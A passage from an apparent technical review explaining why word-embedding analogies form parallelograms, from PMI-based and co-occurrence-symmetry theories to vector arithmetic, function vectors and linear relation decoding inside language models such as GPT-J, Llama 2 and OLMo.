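$$\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{king})}{p(\chi\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{woman})}\quad\text{for every word }\chi$$

Here p(χ | king) is the probability of finding the word χ in a small window around "king". In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) point out that the ratios p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) and p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman) should both be close to 1 for a word such as "food", above 1 for "he" and below 1 for "she".

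If the condition held exactly and skip-gram matched the PMI table perfectly, the parallelogram would follow in four steps.

1. Dividing p(χ | king) by the overall probability of χ gives the ratio inside the PMI. That overall probability cancels in a comparison of two words, so log p(χ | king) − log p(χ | queen) = PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ).
2. By Levy and Goldberg's formula, each PMI is a dot product plus log k. The two log k terms cancel, which leaves (v_king − v_queen) · v′_χ.
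3. The same holds for "man" and "woman". Setting the two results equal gives (v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman) · v′_χ = 0 for every χ.
4. If the output vectors between them cover every direction of the space, only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with all of them. Therefore v_king − v_queen = v_man − v_woman.

The second step implies that the dot product of a gender offset with any word's output vector is the log of how many times more often that word occurs near the male term than near the female one. This holds for occupations such as "nurse" and "engineer" as well as for words such as "beard".

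The derivation does not explain why the ratios should match, and for some words they may differ widely. Arora and colleagues also list "Elizabeth" among the words with a ratio below 1, but several queens had that name, so its ratio is presumably much further below 1 for king and queen than for man and woman. The derivation also ignores the errors in skip-gram's fit to the PMI table. The explanations from 2015 and 2019 each address part of these problems.

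### Text as a random walk

Arora and colleagues start from a simplified model of how text arises. A topic vector c drifts in small steps over the surface of a sphere, and at each step the process produces word w with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). Words whose vectors point the same way therefore tend to appear close together. If the word vectors are also spread about evenly over all directions, the probabilities come out in a simple form:

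$$\log p(w,w')\approx\frac{\|v_w+v_{w'}\|^2}{2d}-2\log Z,\qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2d}-\log Z$$

Here d is the number of coordinates and Z is a constant. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′) gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. This argument also covers short vectors like those used in practice, whereas Levy and Goldberg's needs vectors with very many coordinates.

The model also suggests why a poor fit does so little harm to analogies. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values, the average error was 17 percent. Solving an analogy involves six dot products, and the best answer usually beats the second best by a small margin, so errors of this size could easily produce the wrong answer. But every word χ in the vocabulary gives one equation for the same offset. With 68,430 words and 300 coordinates, there are about 228 equations for each unknown. If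 the errors behave randomly, they largely average out, and the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(68,430/300), or 15.

Tests support some of the model's predictions. The model treats the sum Z as constant, and across 1,000 random topic vectors it stayed mostly within 10 percent of its mean. The model also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises with the log of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.75 in the paper's own vectors, but much weaker in word2vec and GloVe.

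The even spread over all directions is harder to defend. If it held, no direction would matter more than any other. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that in counts from Wikipedia a few directions account for much more of the pattern than the rest, and that the strongest ones correspond to recognisable meanings. The model also gives each word a single vector for both roles, as centre word and as neighbour. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, argue that this is incompatible with real PMI tables. Arora and colleagues also assume the ratio condition, so they explain why approximate ratios are good enough, but not why gender changes the surroundings of "king" and "man" in the same way.

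### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales tried to ground the condition in meaning. In their terms, "king" paraphrases the pair {man, royal} if the words found around "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. One pair can also paraphrase another, and the analogy man : king :: woman : queen means that {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}.

Write PMI_w for the list of w's PMI values with all the words in the vocabulary. They showed that

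$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{queen}}=\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{king}}-\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{man}}+\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{woman}}+\rho+(\sigma_{kw}-\sigma_{qm})-(\tau_{kw}-\tau_{qm})$$

where kw stands for the pair king and woman, and qm for queen and man. The paraphrase error ρ compares the surroundings of the two pairs:

$$\rho(\chi)=\log\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{queen},\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{king},\text{woman})}$$

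The other terms are dependence errors. τ_kw is the log of how much more often "king" and "woman" share a window than they would by chance, and σ_kw is the same quantity for windows that contain χ. If "king" and "woman" depend on each other about as strongly as "queen" and "man" do, these terms cancel. Log k also cancels, because the analogy adds as many vectors as it subtracts.

The equation is an identity, true of any four words for which all the probabilities are above zero. It explains analogies only if the error terms are small when an analogy works, and Fournier and Dunbar checked whether they are. They found that only 16 percent of the pairs the equation requires for the BATS test set ever occur together in text8 within a window of five words. The error terms are undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had avoided this problem by assuming a large enough corpus and window. But the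 skip-gram vectors that Fournier and Dunbar trained on the same text with the same window reached the expected scores on BATS, so those analogies can't have depended on windows containing both "king" and "woman" if the text had none.

Where the terms were defined, the paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence errors, but not small enough to explain why analogies succeed. Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased a given pair. If small paraphrase error were the reason for success, the pair from the analogy should come near the top. Its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. The identity still divides up the error correctly, but the explanation based on it fails on real text.

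### Which approximation skip-gram learns

All these accounts treat word vectors as a stand-in for the PMI table, but 200 coordinates can't reproduce the table, so training can only approximate it. Singular value decomposition computes the approximation with the smallest total squared error, but this makes very bad word vectors. PMI is a logarithm that heads towards minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever occur together, and the procedure uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. Levy and Goldberg had already noticed that skip-gram did better on analogies, and suspected this was because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

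Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approached the problem from the other end. Instead of approximating the solution of the exact problem, they simplified the problem and solved it exactly. They used one vector per word instead of two and replaced the log terms in the loss with a polynomial that is accurate for small dot products. Up to a constant, a pair with dot product x then contributes

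$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)$$

to the loss, which is smallest at

$$x=M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

M* measures how far a pair's frequency departs from chance. It is almost identical to PMI for pairs that are 1.2 times as common as chance predicts (both are about 0.18), but lower for pairs 8 times as common (1.56, compared with 2.08 for PMI). For pairs that never occur, M* is −2 while PMI is minus infinity, so rare pairs no longer dominate when M* is used. If all pairs are also weighted equally, finding the best vectors becomes a standard problem in linear algebra.

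Its solution uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the table M* assigns one number to each word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table's pattern that assignment accounts for. For two words i and j, adding up λ · e(i) · e(j) over all eigenvectors e restores the cell M*_ij. Keeping only the d largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation with d coordinates, in which word i has the vector

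$$\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,e_1(i),\;\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,e_2(i),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,e_d(i)\big)$$

Training that starts from very small random vectors learns these coordinates one after another. Each stays near zero for a while, then grows quickly and levels off. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the coordinate's eigenvalue, so a coordinate with twice the eigenvalue appears in about half the time. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer coordinates.

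On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the first three coordinates corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones" and "scott". By the hundredth coordinate, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme. Actual word2vec vectors had very similar leading coordinates, and their scores on the 2013 analogy questions were also close:

| Vectors (10,000 words, 200 coordinates) | Analogy score, percent |
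|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 |
| Training on the simplified loss | 65.1 |
| Direct calculation from M* | 66.3 |
| Direct calculation from PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6 |
| Direct calculation from PMI | 8.4 |

The calculation from M* gives every pair the same weight and still comes within two points of word2vec. The weighting that Levy and Goldberg suggested is therefore not essential when the table has no extreme values.

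In the solution, the offsets for a given relation also behaved like one shared vector plus random noise. Most of the shared vector lay in a few leading coordinates. As training adds coordinates, the shared vector grows at first, but later coordinates add mostly noise. This fits the weak agreement among offsets that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar had found in word2vec. If all offsets in a relation contain the same shared vector and their noise is unrelated, an average cosine of 0.3 between them means that the shared vector makes up about 30 percent of their squared length.

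Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe or the usual arrangement with two vectors per word. Their solution gives the vectors that follow from a table of counts, but it does not explain why relations such as gender have a shared part.

### Two attributes and four words

Korchinski and colleagues suggest that words behave like lists of attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female, and that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. Two words occur together more often than expected by chance if they share a value for an attribute and less often if they differ, and the effects of the separate attributes multiply.

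Suppose that the factor for royalty is 1.6 if two words agree and 0.4 if they differ, and that for gender it is 1.5 and 0.5. "King" and "queen" then occur together at 1.6 · 0.5 = 0.8 times the chance rate. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **queen** | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **man** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| **woman** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

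In every column, the king row divided by the queen row equals the man row divided by the woman row. Both ratios are 3 in the columns for the two male words and 1/3 in the columns for the two female words. The ratio condition holds exactly because the attributes are independent. "King" and "queen" have the same royalty factor with any third word, so that factor cancels in the division.

Exact ratios don't guarantee exact offsets, however. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Each cell of the table is then

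$$(1+0.6\,r_ir_j)(1+0.5\,g_ig_j)=1+0.6\,r_ir_j+0.5\,g_ig_j+0.3\,(r_ig_i)(r_jg_j)$$

For dot products to reproduce this sum, each word's vector needs one coordinate per term, equal to the word's value for that term multiplied by the square root of the term's coefficient. That gives (1, 0.77r, 0.71g, 0.55rg). The last coordinate is positive for "king" and "woman" and negative for "queen" and "man", a meaningless grouping. King minus queen is (0, 0, 1.41, 1.10), while man minus woman is (0, 0, 1.41, −1.10). The cosine between these offsets is only 0.25.

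Taking the logarithm of the table turns the product of the two factors into a sum, and the meaningless term disappears:

$$\log M_{ij}=-0.37+0.69\,r_ir_j+0.55\,g_ig_j$$

The constant is the same for all words, so it cancels in any offset and leaves a vector (0.83r, 0.74g) for each word. "King" is at (0.83, 0.74), "queen" at (0.83, −0.74), "man" at (−0.83, 0.74) and "woman" at (−0.83, −0.74). These are the corners of a rectangle, and king − man + woman exactly equals queen. The same calculation with M*, which is similar but not identical to the log, gives offsets with a cosine of about 0.80.

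The algebra is the same with more attributes. Raw counts produce extra coordinates for every combination of attributes, whereas log counts produce only one coordinate per attribute and a constant. In the raw table, single attributes tend to have larger eigenvalues than their combinations, so vectors with few coordinates can still solve analogies, but they get worse at it as more coordinates are added. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia, vectors built from log counts scored higher than those built from raw counts and kept their accuracy as the number of coordinates grew.

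Real vocabularies lack most combinations of attributes, but this has little effect on analogies. In a simulation with 12 attributes, and so 4,096 possible words, analogies still worked very well with 85 percent of the words removed and noise added to the remaining counts. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit the model because one list of attributes can't describe them.

### Deleting the pairs

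Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had earlier found, puzzlingly, that removing every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", hardly affected the analogies that involved them.

The attribute model predicts this. With 8 attributes there are 256 words, and the table has 65,536 cells. Deleting the counts for all 128 pairs that differ only in gender affects 256 cells, or 0.4 percent of the table. "King" and "queen" still differ in how often they occur near other words, and those differences determine the offset. In general, the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the deletion grows only with the square root of that number. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia counts by setting the cells for one relation at a time to chance level, and accuracy fell only slightly. With very many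 coordinates, however, noise from the deletion eventually spoils the analogies.

For gender, this means the offset between "he" and "she" summarises differences spread over the whole vocabulary. It doesn't depend on sentences that mention both words, and removing a limited set of sentences would leave most of the differences in place.

### Months, years and places

Gender has two values in this model, but the time of year varies continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to such attributes in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of months between them, so the figure for January and February would be the same as for June and July.

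Call this value C(n) for months that are n apart, and number the months from 0 to 11. To find the eigenvectors of the table, try the assignment cos(2πm/12) for month m. Multiplying the table by it gives, for month i,

$$\sum_{m}C(m-i)\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12}=\Big[\sum_{n}C(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The sine terms drop out because C is the same forwards and backwards. The result is the original assignment multiplied by a constant, so the assignment is an eigenvector, and the matching sine wave is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If C falls off smoothly with distance, these two slow waves have the largest eigenvalues of all the waves. Used as coordinates, they put January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), so the months form a circle. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add ripples to the circle.

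On a circle of months, the offset from January to February points the opposite way from the offset from July to August. The relation "one month later" therefore has no constant offset, although it is derived from the same kind of counts as the nearly constant offset for gender.

Years run in a line instead of repeating, so their leading coordinates trace an open curve. A weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear formula can recover the year from a word vector. If the formula uses r coordinates, its squared error falls roughly as 1/r. For places, which need two numbers, the squared error falls as 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many coordinates. The team found the predicted curves in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading coordinates in both varied slowly across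 the map.

When Karkada and colleagues (2026) removed all counts of months occurring near each other from a table of 25,000 words, vectors with 1,000 coordinates still placed the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The information about their order comes from words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", which occur more often near some months than near others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

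### Chords, stars and family trees

A shift by one month is a symmetry, a change that leaves the counts as they were. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, proved a version of the result for other kinds of symmetry. If a mathematical group describes the symmetries, the standard building blocks of that group's theory determine the possible coordinates, and the text determines only how strong each one is. For the months, these building blocks are sine and cosine waves.

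They tested the theory on music. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords occur close together barely changes when both are moved up by the same interval or inverted so that major and minor swap. A table of these frequencies that has both symmetries exactly needs 19 numbers instead of 300 and still accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the real table. The theory then predicts a circle of fifths, the traditional arrangement in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. The predicted positions matched those calculated from the chorales with an average cosine of 0.98. The same structure appeared in ChordBERT, a small contextual model trained on chord sequences.

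For stars and constellations, the corresponding assumption is that co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. This predicts that their representations form a sphere with finer patterns on it. Storan and colleagues found both in the hidden states of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 objects. Positions on the sphere matched the real sky with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. Counts from four old stargazing guides gave 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The guides had 131,000 words, and simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the model. Text8 is 130 times as large as the guides but showed no relation between co-occurrence and position, so the right statistics can be confined to one kind of writing. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that most families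 of words have no obvious symmetry like this.

Categories need a different measure of distance. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with each noun under the broader category it belongs to. On average, the more steps separate two words in this tree, the less often they occur together. Nava and Wyart proved that, in an idealised tree with two branches at each fork, the leading eigenvectors separate the broad categories first. In their example of living things, one coordinate distinguishes plants from animals, and the next two distinguish flowers from trees and birds from fish. The pattern appeared in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, where it was much stronger than for shuffled words.

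Other researchers had already found that in language models the step from a category to a subcategory, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the vector for the category itself. They interpreted this as a useful design because it lets the model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles without a language model, using a formula in which co-occurrence decreases with distance in the tree. The arrangement can therefore be explained without assuming that it is useful to a model, though it may be.

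### What pair counts leave out

The regularities follow from how words are distributed in English text, which contextual models also learn from. These results therefore make it unlikely that the regularities are a by-product of storing one vector per word. Karkada and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between words before more complicated ones, so pair counts would influence the vectors early in training.

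For contextual models, though, the evidence is only that they show patterns similar to those in word vectors. The proofs apply to word vectors fitted to a table of counts, and no one has yet extended them to the training of a full language model. The deletion experiments changed the counts behind word vectors, so a closer test would train a contextual model on altered text and check whether its hidden states change as predicted. The researchers also chose months, chords and stars because their counts have a simple form, which favours the theory.

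A table of pair counts also doesn't record word order beyond what fits in a window, or distinguish one use of a word from another. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their tests. Karkada and colleagues (2026) show that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a more regular circle from one layer of a language model to the next. The model uses the rest of the sentence to correct a position that the counts alone would get wrong, and the theory doesn't explain how.

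## Repeating the arithmetic inside a language model

Llama-2-7b, a 32-layer language model from Meta, has a different hidden state for "king" at every layer and in every sentence. Anyone repeating the analogy experiments has to pick one of these states and decide which words may count as answers. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear structure is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

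### Layer, token, context and candidates

The last layer is the easiest to use. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* fed single words to several models, took the final hidden state, and applied the additive formula to the BATS analogies with the exclusion rule, using about 80,000 words from WordNet as candidates.

| Vectors | BATS score, percent |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 34.8 |
| word2vec | 32.3 |
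| Llama 2 | 14.5 |
| OLMo | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 4.9 |

GloVe and word2vec had a slight advantage because their tables lack many of the WordNet words, which left only 50,000 to 60,000 candidates, but that can't explain a gap of this size. The gap more likely comes from the choice of layer. The last hidden state is used to predict the next token, so after "king" it has to favour words that could follow "king", which differs from representing what a king is. OpenAI's ADA-002 and Google's PaLM-Gecko, which are designed to produce vectors, scored 41.2 and 39.8 percent.

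The choice of token matters because models split rarer words into pieces. For example, GPT-2 splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". In a model that processes each token using only the text up to that point, only the last piece can reflect the whole word, so researchers usually use that piece.

A word on its own may be ambiguous. For example, "real" is Brazil's currency as well as an adjective. Putting the word in a sentence can settle its meaning, but the hidden state then also carries information about the rest of the sentence.

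Finally, a static embedding table supplies the list of possible answers. With hidden states, the experimenter has to build that list by running every candidate word through the model and storing the result. The test is easier with fewer candidates.

### Arithmetic on part of a hidden state

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that raw hidden states do poorly because much of their content is unrelated to meaning. For example, the state for "boat" may also encode that the word is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat".

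The made-up vectors for king, queen, man and woman show how this could spoil an analogy. King minus man plus woman was (1, −0.2, 0.3), which is closer to king than to queen because of the third coordinate, the one unrelated to royalty or gender. Without that coordinate, the sum is (1, −0.2), which matches queen exactly.

To find the relevant part of Llama-2-7b's hidden states, Feucht and colleagues used its attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each head has a value matrix V, which compresses the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state to 128, and an output matrix O, which expands the result back to 4,096. The product OV therefore determines what the head can copy from a token. Earlier work had identified "concept" heads, which copy the meaning of a previous word, and "token" heads, which copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices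 of the top 80 concept heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model:

$$L=\sum_{h\in C}O_hV_h$$

The test then ran as follows.

1. Put the same words in front of every item in the task, such as "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece".
2. Take the hidden state of the item's last token at a chosen layer.
3. Multiply it by L.
4. Compute Athens − Greece + China from the results and check whether Beijing is the nearest neighbour.

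With this matrix, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for the raw hidden states. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as prompting the model with five examples. For family words such as uncle and aunt, the concept heads also did better than the raw states, the token heads and the sum of all heads. Llama-2-7b's hidden states therefore contain a usable gender offset, at least among words that are male or female by definition.

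The token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as code : coding and quick : quickly, while the concept heads worked better for meaning. Noun plurals worked with either set, but verb forms such as search : searches worked only with the token heads. Neither set beat the sum of all heads for adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. For both sets, reducing L to 256 dimensions did not lower accuracy, so the arithmetic uses only a small part of the space.

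Removing the introductory words made accuracy much lower on currencies but slightly higher on well-known capitals and on nationalities.

The 80 percent is not directly comparable with GloVe's 72 percent on the 2013 questions. Feucht and colleagues searched only among the words of the task, which made their test easier. The family category has 23 pairs, so there were at most 46 candidates, compared with up to a million in the static tests. But they kept the question words among the candidates, which made the test harder, and wrong answers were often one of those words. Linzen found the same failure in static vectors without the exclusion rule.

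The comparison between 80 and 47 percent is fair because both figures are based on the same candidates. But the paper reports neither Linzen's baselines nor a test with shuffled pairs, so it's unclear how much of the 80 percent comes from the offset.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

In those experiments, the researchers added and subtracted the vectors themselves, outside the model. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for similar arithmetic in the model's own computation.

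Each layer of such a model adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Merullo and colleagues (2023) applied the output layer after every layer to see which word the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one example of a country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it switched to "Warsaw". The feed-forward network caused the switch:

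$$x_{19}=\tilde x_{19}+o_{19}$$

Here x̃₁₉ is the state just before the feed-forward step, when "Poland" is still the top word, and o₁₉ is the vector that the step adds.

If o₁₉ represents "capital of" and not "Warsaw", it should also turn China into Beijing. To test this, the team needed a text that would lead the model to predict "China" without hinting at capitals. They repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". When they replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland question, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

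One vector can map both Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing only if the two offsets are roughly parallel, as in the parallelogram model of analogy.

Across all the countries tested, the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place on average and came first in 21.3 percent of cases. The most common failure, seen with about 37 percent of countries, was that the vector had no real effect. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5 percent of cases, and subtracting it made words lowercase. A vector for the past tense succeeded in 7.8 percent. These rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt, and nothing else in the nonsense text made a capital a likely output.

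In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but those for capital cities and verb tenses had only weak effects. The right layers may differ between models, and Merullo and colleagues had found those for GPT-2 Medium partly by hand. When the answer already appeared in the prompt, the switch from country to capital disappeared, because the model could copy the answer using attention. The pattern was also missing for relations in which several items share an answer, such as country to language, and it appeared only sometimes for noun plurals.

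*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified transformer can learn to answer by adding a task vector to the question word's vector. It learned this when trained on question-and-answer sentences, but not when trained on word pairs alone. The proof assumes that each answer's vector already equals the question word's vector plus a shared component, apart from noise. It therefore explains how training could learn to use parallel offsets, but not why they exist, which other theories, such as those based on word counts, try to explain. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some facts with one-token answers.

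### Function vectors

A language model can often work out a task from examples alone. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it will usually continue with "small". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether a vector inside the model represents the task itself, separately from the words in the examples.

They first recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token of many antonym prompts. Next, they scrambled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task. The function vector v for a task t is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads:

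$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, the set A has 10 heads out of 448.

Todd and colleagues gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector v to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only words that the model gets right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7 percent of the time with the vector and 0.3 percent without it.

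The antonym task shows that a function vector is not an offset, although both are single fixed vectors that work for many words. If adding an offset v to "big" gave "small" and adding v to "small" gave "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Feucht and colleagues expected their arithmetic to fail on likely : unlikely for the same reason. Yet the function vector for antonyms worked 48 percent of the time in GPT-J.

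Function vectors work when added in a model's early and middle layers but have almost no effect in the late ones. An offset that simply moved one word to another would still work in the late layers, as the vectors in GPT-2 Medium do. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers computation in later layers that finds the answer.

Function vectors can themselves form parallelograms. From tasks on lists of countries, the team calculated

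$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last item}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first item}}$$

For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", this combined vector should produce Paris, the capital of the last country. It was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a function vector extracted from examples of the task and 32 percent for the model when given ten examples. The same arithmetic failed when the task was to translate the last item into French, where it was right 6 percent of the time. So some of the regularity that the original experiments looked for between words is now found between tasks.

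Other researchers have worked with task vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that these come directly from the hidden state instead of from selected heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that both task vectors and function vectors tend to work only when taken from the colon token just before an answer. In the same study, attempts to use function vectors without examples failed in Google's Gemma 3 models, so the method doesn't transfer automatically to newer models.

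### From an offset to a matrix

Adding a fixed vector is the simplest way to get from one word to another. Multiplying by a matrix first is more flexible. For example, the circle of months has no constant offset for "one month later", but a matrix that rotates the circle by 30 degrees moves every month forward by one.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads whose OV matrix maps an item to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". They found these heads in language models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In the head they examined most closely, tokens such as "2", "32" and "February" shared a component for the final digit of their position in a list, so the mechanism need not be a rotation.

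Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied the idea to facts. In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of "Davis" at a middle layer and F(s) the last hidden state before the model predicts "trumpet". F covers many layers of non-linear computation. Near a known example s₀, however, one can approximate it by a straight line:

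$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0)$$

The matrix W, called the Jacobian, records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. If s and F(s) were single numbers, W would be the slope of the curve at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W over eight musicians. Because the average underestimated how much the output changes, they multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1. This gives one formula for the whole relation, βWs + b. If βW left s unchanged, the formula would simply add the offset b to s.

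They evaluated the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same first token as the full model for new subjects. Causality tests whether the model really depends on this part of s. To make the model predict "guitar" for Miles Davis, one takes the output o′ for a guitarist and runs the formula backwards (with β left out):

$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

Adding Δs to the state for "Davis" should then change the prediction.

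For 48 percent of the 47 relations, the formula matched GPT-J on a majority of subjects. An offset alone did worse, so the matrix was necessary for these relations. No linear method worked well for some other relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear formula agreed with it more than 6 percent of the time. The dataset also includes stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation.

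The results here also depended on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the formula worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its accuracy fell sharply. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name, accuracy kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that later hidden states drop facts about the current word in favour of information about what comes next, which would also explain why final hidden states scored poorly on BATS.

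The formula can recover facts that a model has stored but doesn't output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeats the mistake. When the formula was applied to the hidden state of the subject's name (here, England), its top answer was correct in 54 percent of such cases, compared with 2 percent for the model's own output.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

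Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why some relations fit a linear formula and others don't. They used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact, such as France and Paris, occurred in the same training passage. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

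Relations were almost perfectly linear, with an average causality score over 0.9, once their joint occurrences passed a threshold. This was about 1,000 for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion. The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference. The results suggest that larger models need fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

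Below the threshold, the linear formula can fail even when the model gives the correct answer. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when given examples, but causality was only 44 percent.

Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the deletion experiments on static vectors, where the joint occurrences of "king" and "queen" hardly mattered. Traces of gender are spread over the whole vocabulary, while the link between a star and its constellation may appear almost only in sentences that mention both. The 2025 study also measured a correlation without deleting any text, so the number of joint occurrences may partly reflect how much text there is about a subject.

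Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear formula agreed with the model for 87.5 percent of country-capital pairs but only 7.5 percent of person-father pairs. They built a readout from prompts such as "France is known for", which don't specify the relation being tested. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more often the linear formula tended to agree with the model, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Whether a fact is linearly readable therefore depends largely on how prominent it is in the subject's hidden state.

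Their analysis also shows how a high faithfulness score can mislead. The formula for a person's university did better than the readout predicted, but for 54 of the 91 people the first token of the model's answer was "University". The formula for the gender of a first name also did better than predicted, but it has only two possible answers. A faithful formula for gender is therefore weaker evidence of rich linear structure than an equally faithful one for capitals.

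### Asking the question in words

In 2013, arithmetic was the only way to get an answer to an analogy question out of a table of word vectors. A language model can complete "king is to queen as man is to" directly, so the analogy test is no longer useful for comparing models. The results for CEOs in GPT-J and constellations in OLMo show that a model can answer correctly even when linear methods don't find the answer. A low score may therefore indicate how the model stores a relation, but not whether it can answer questions about it.

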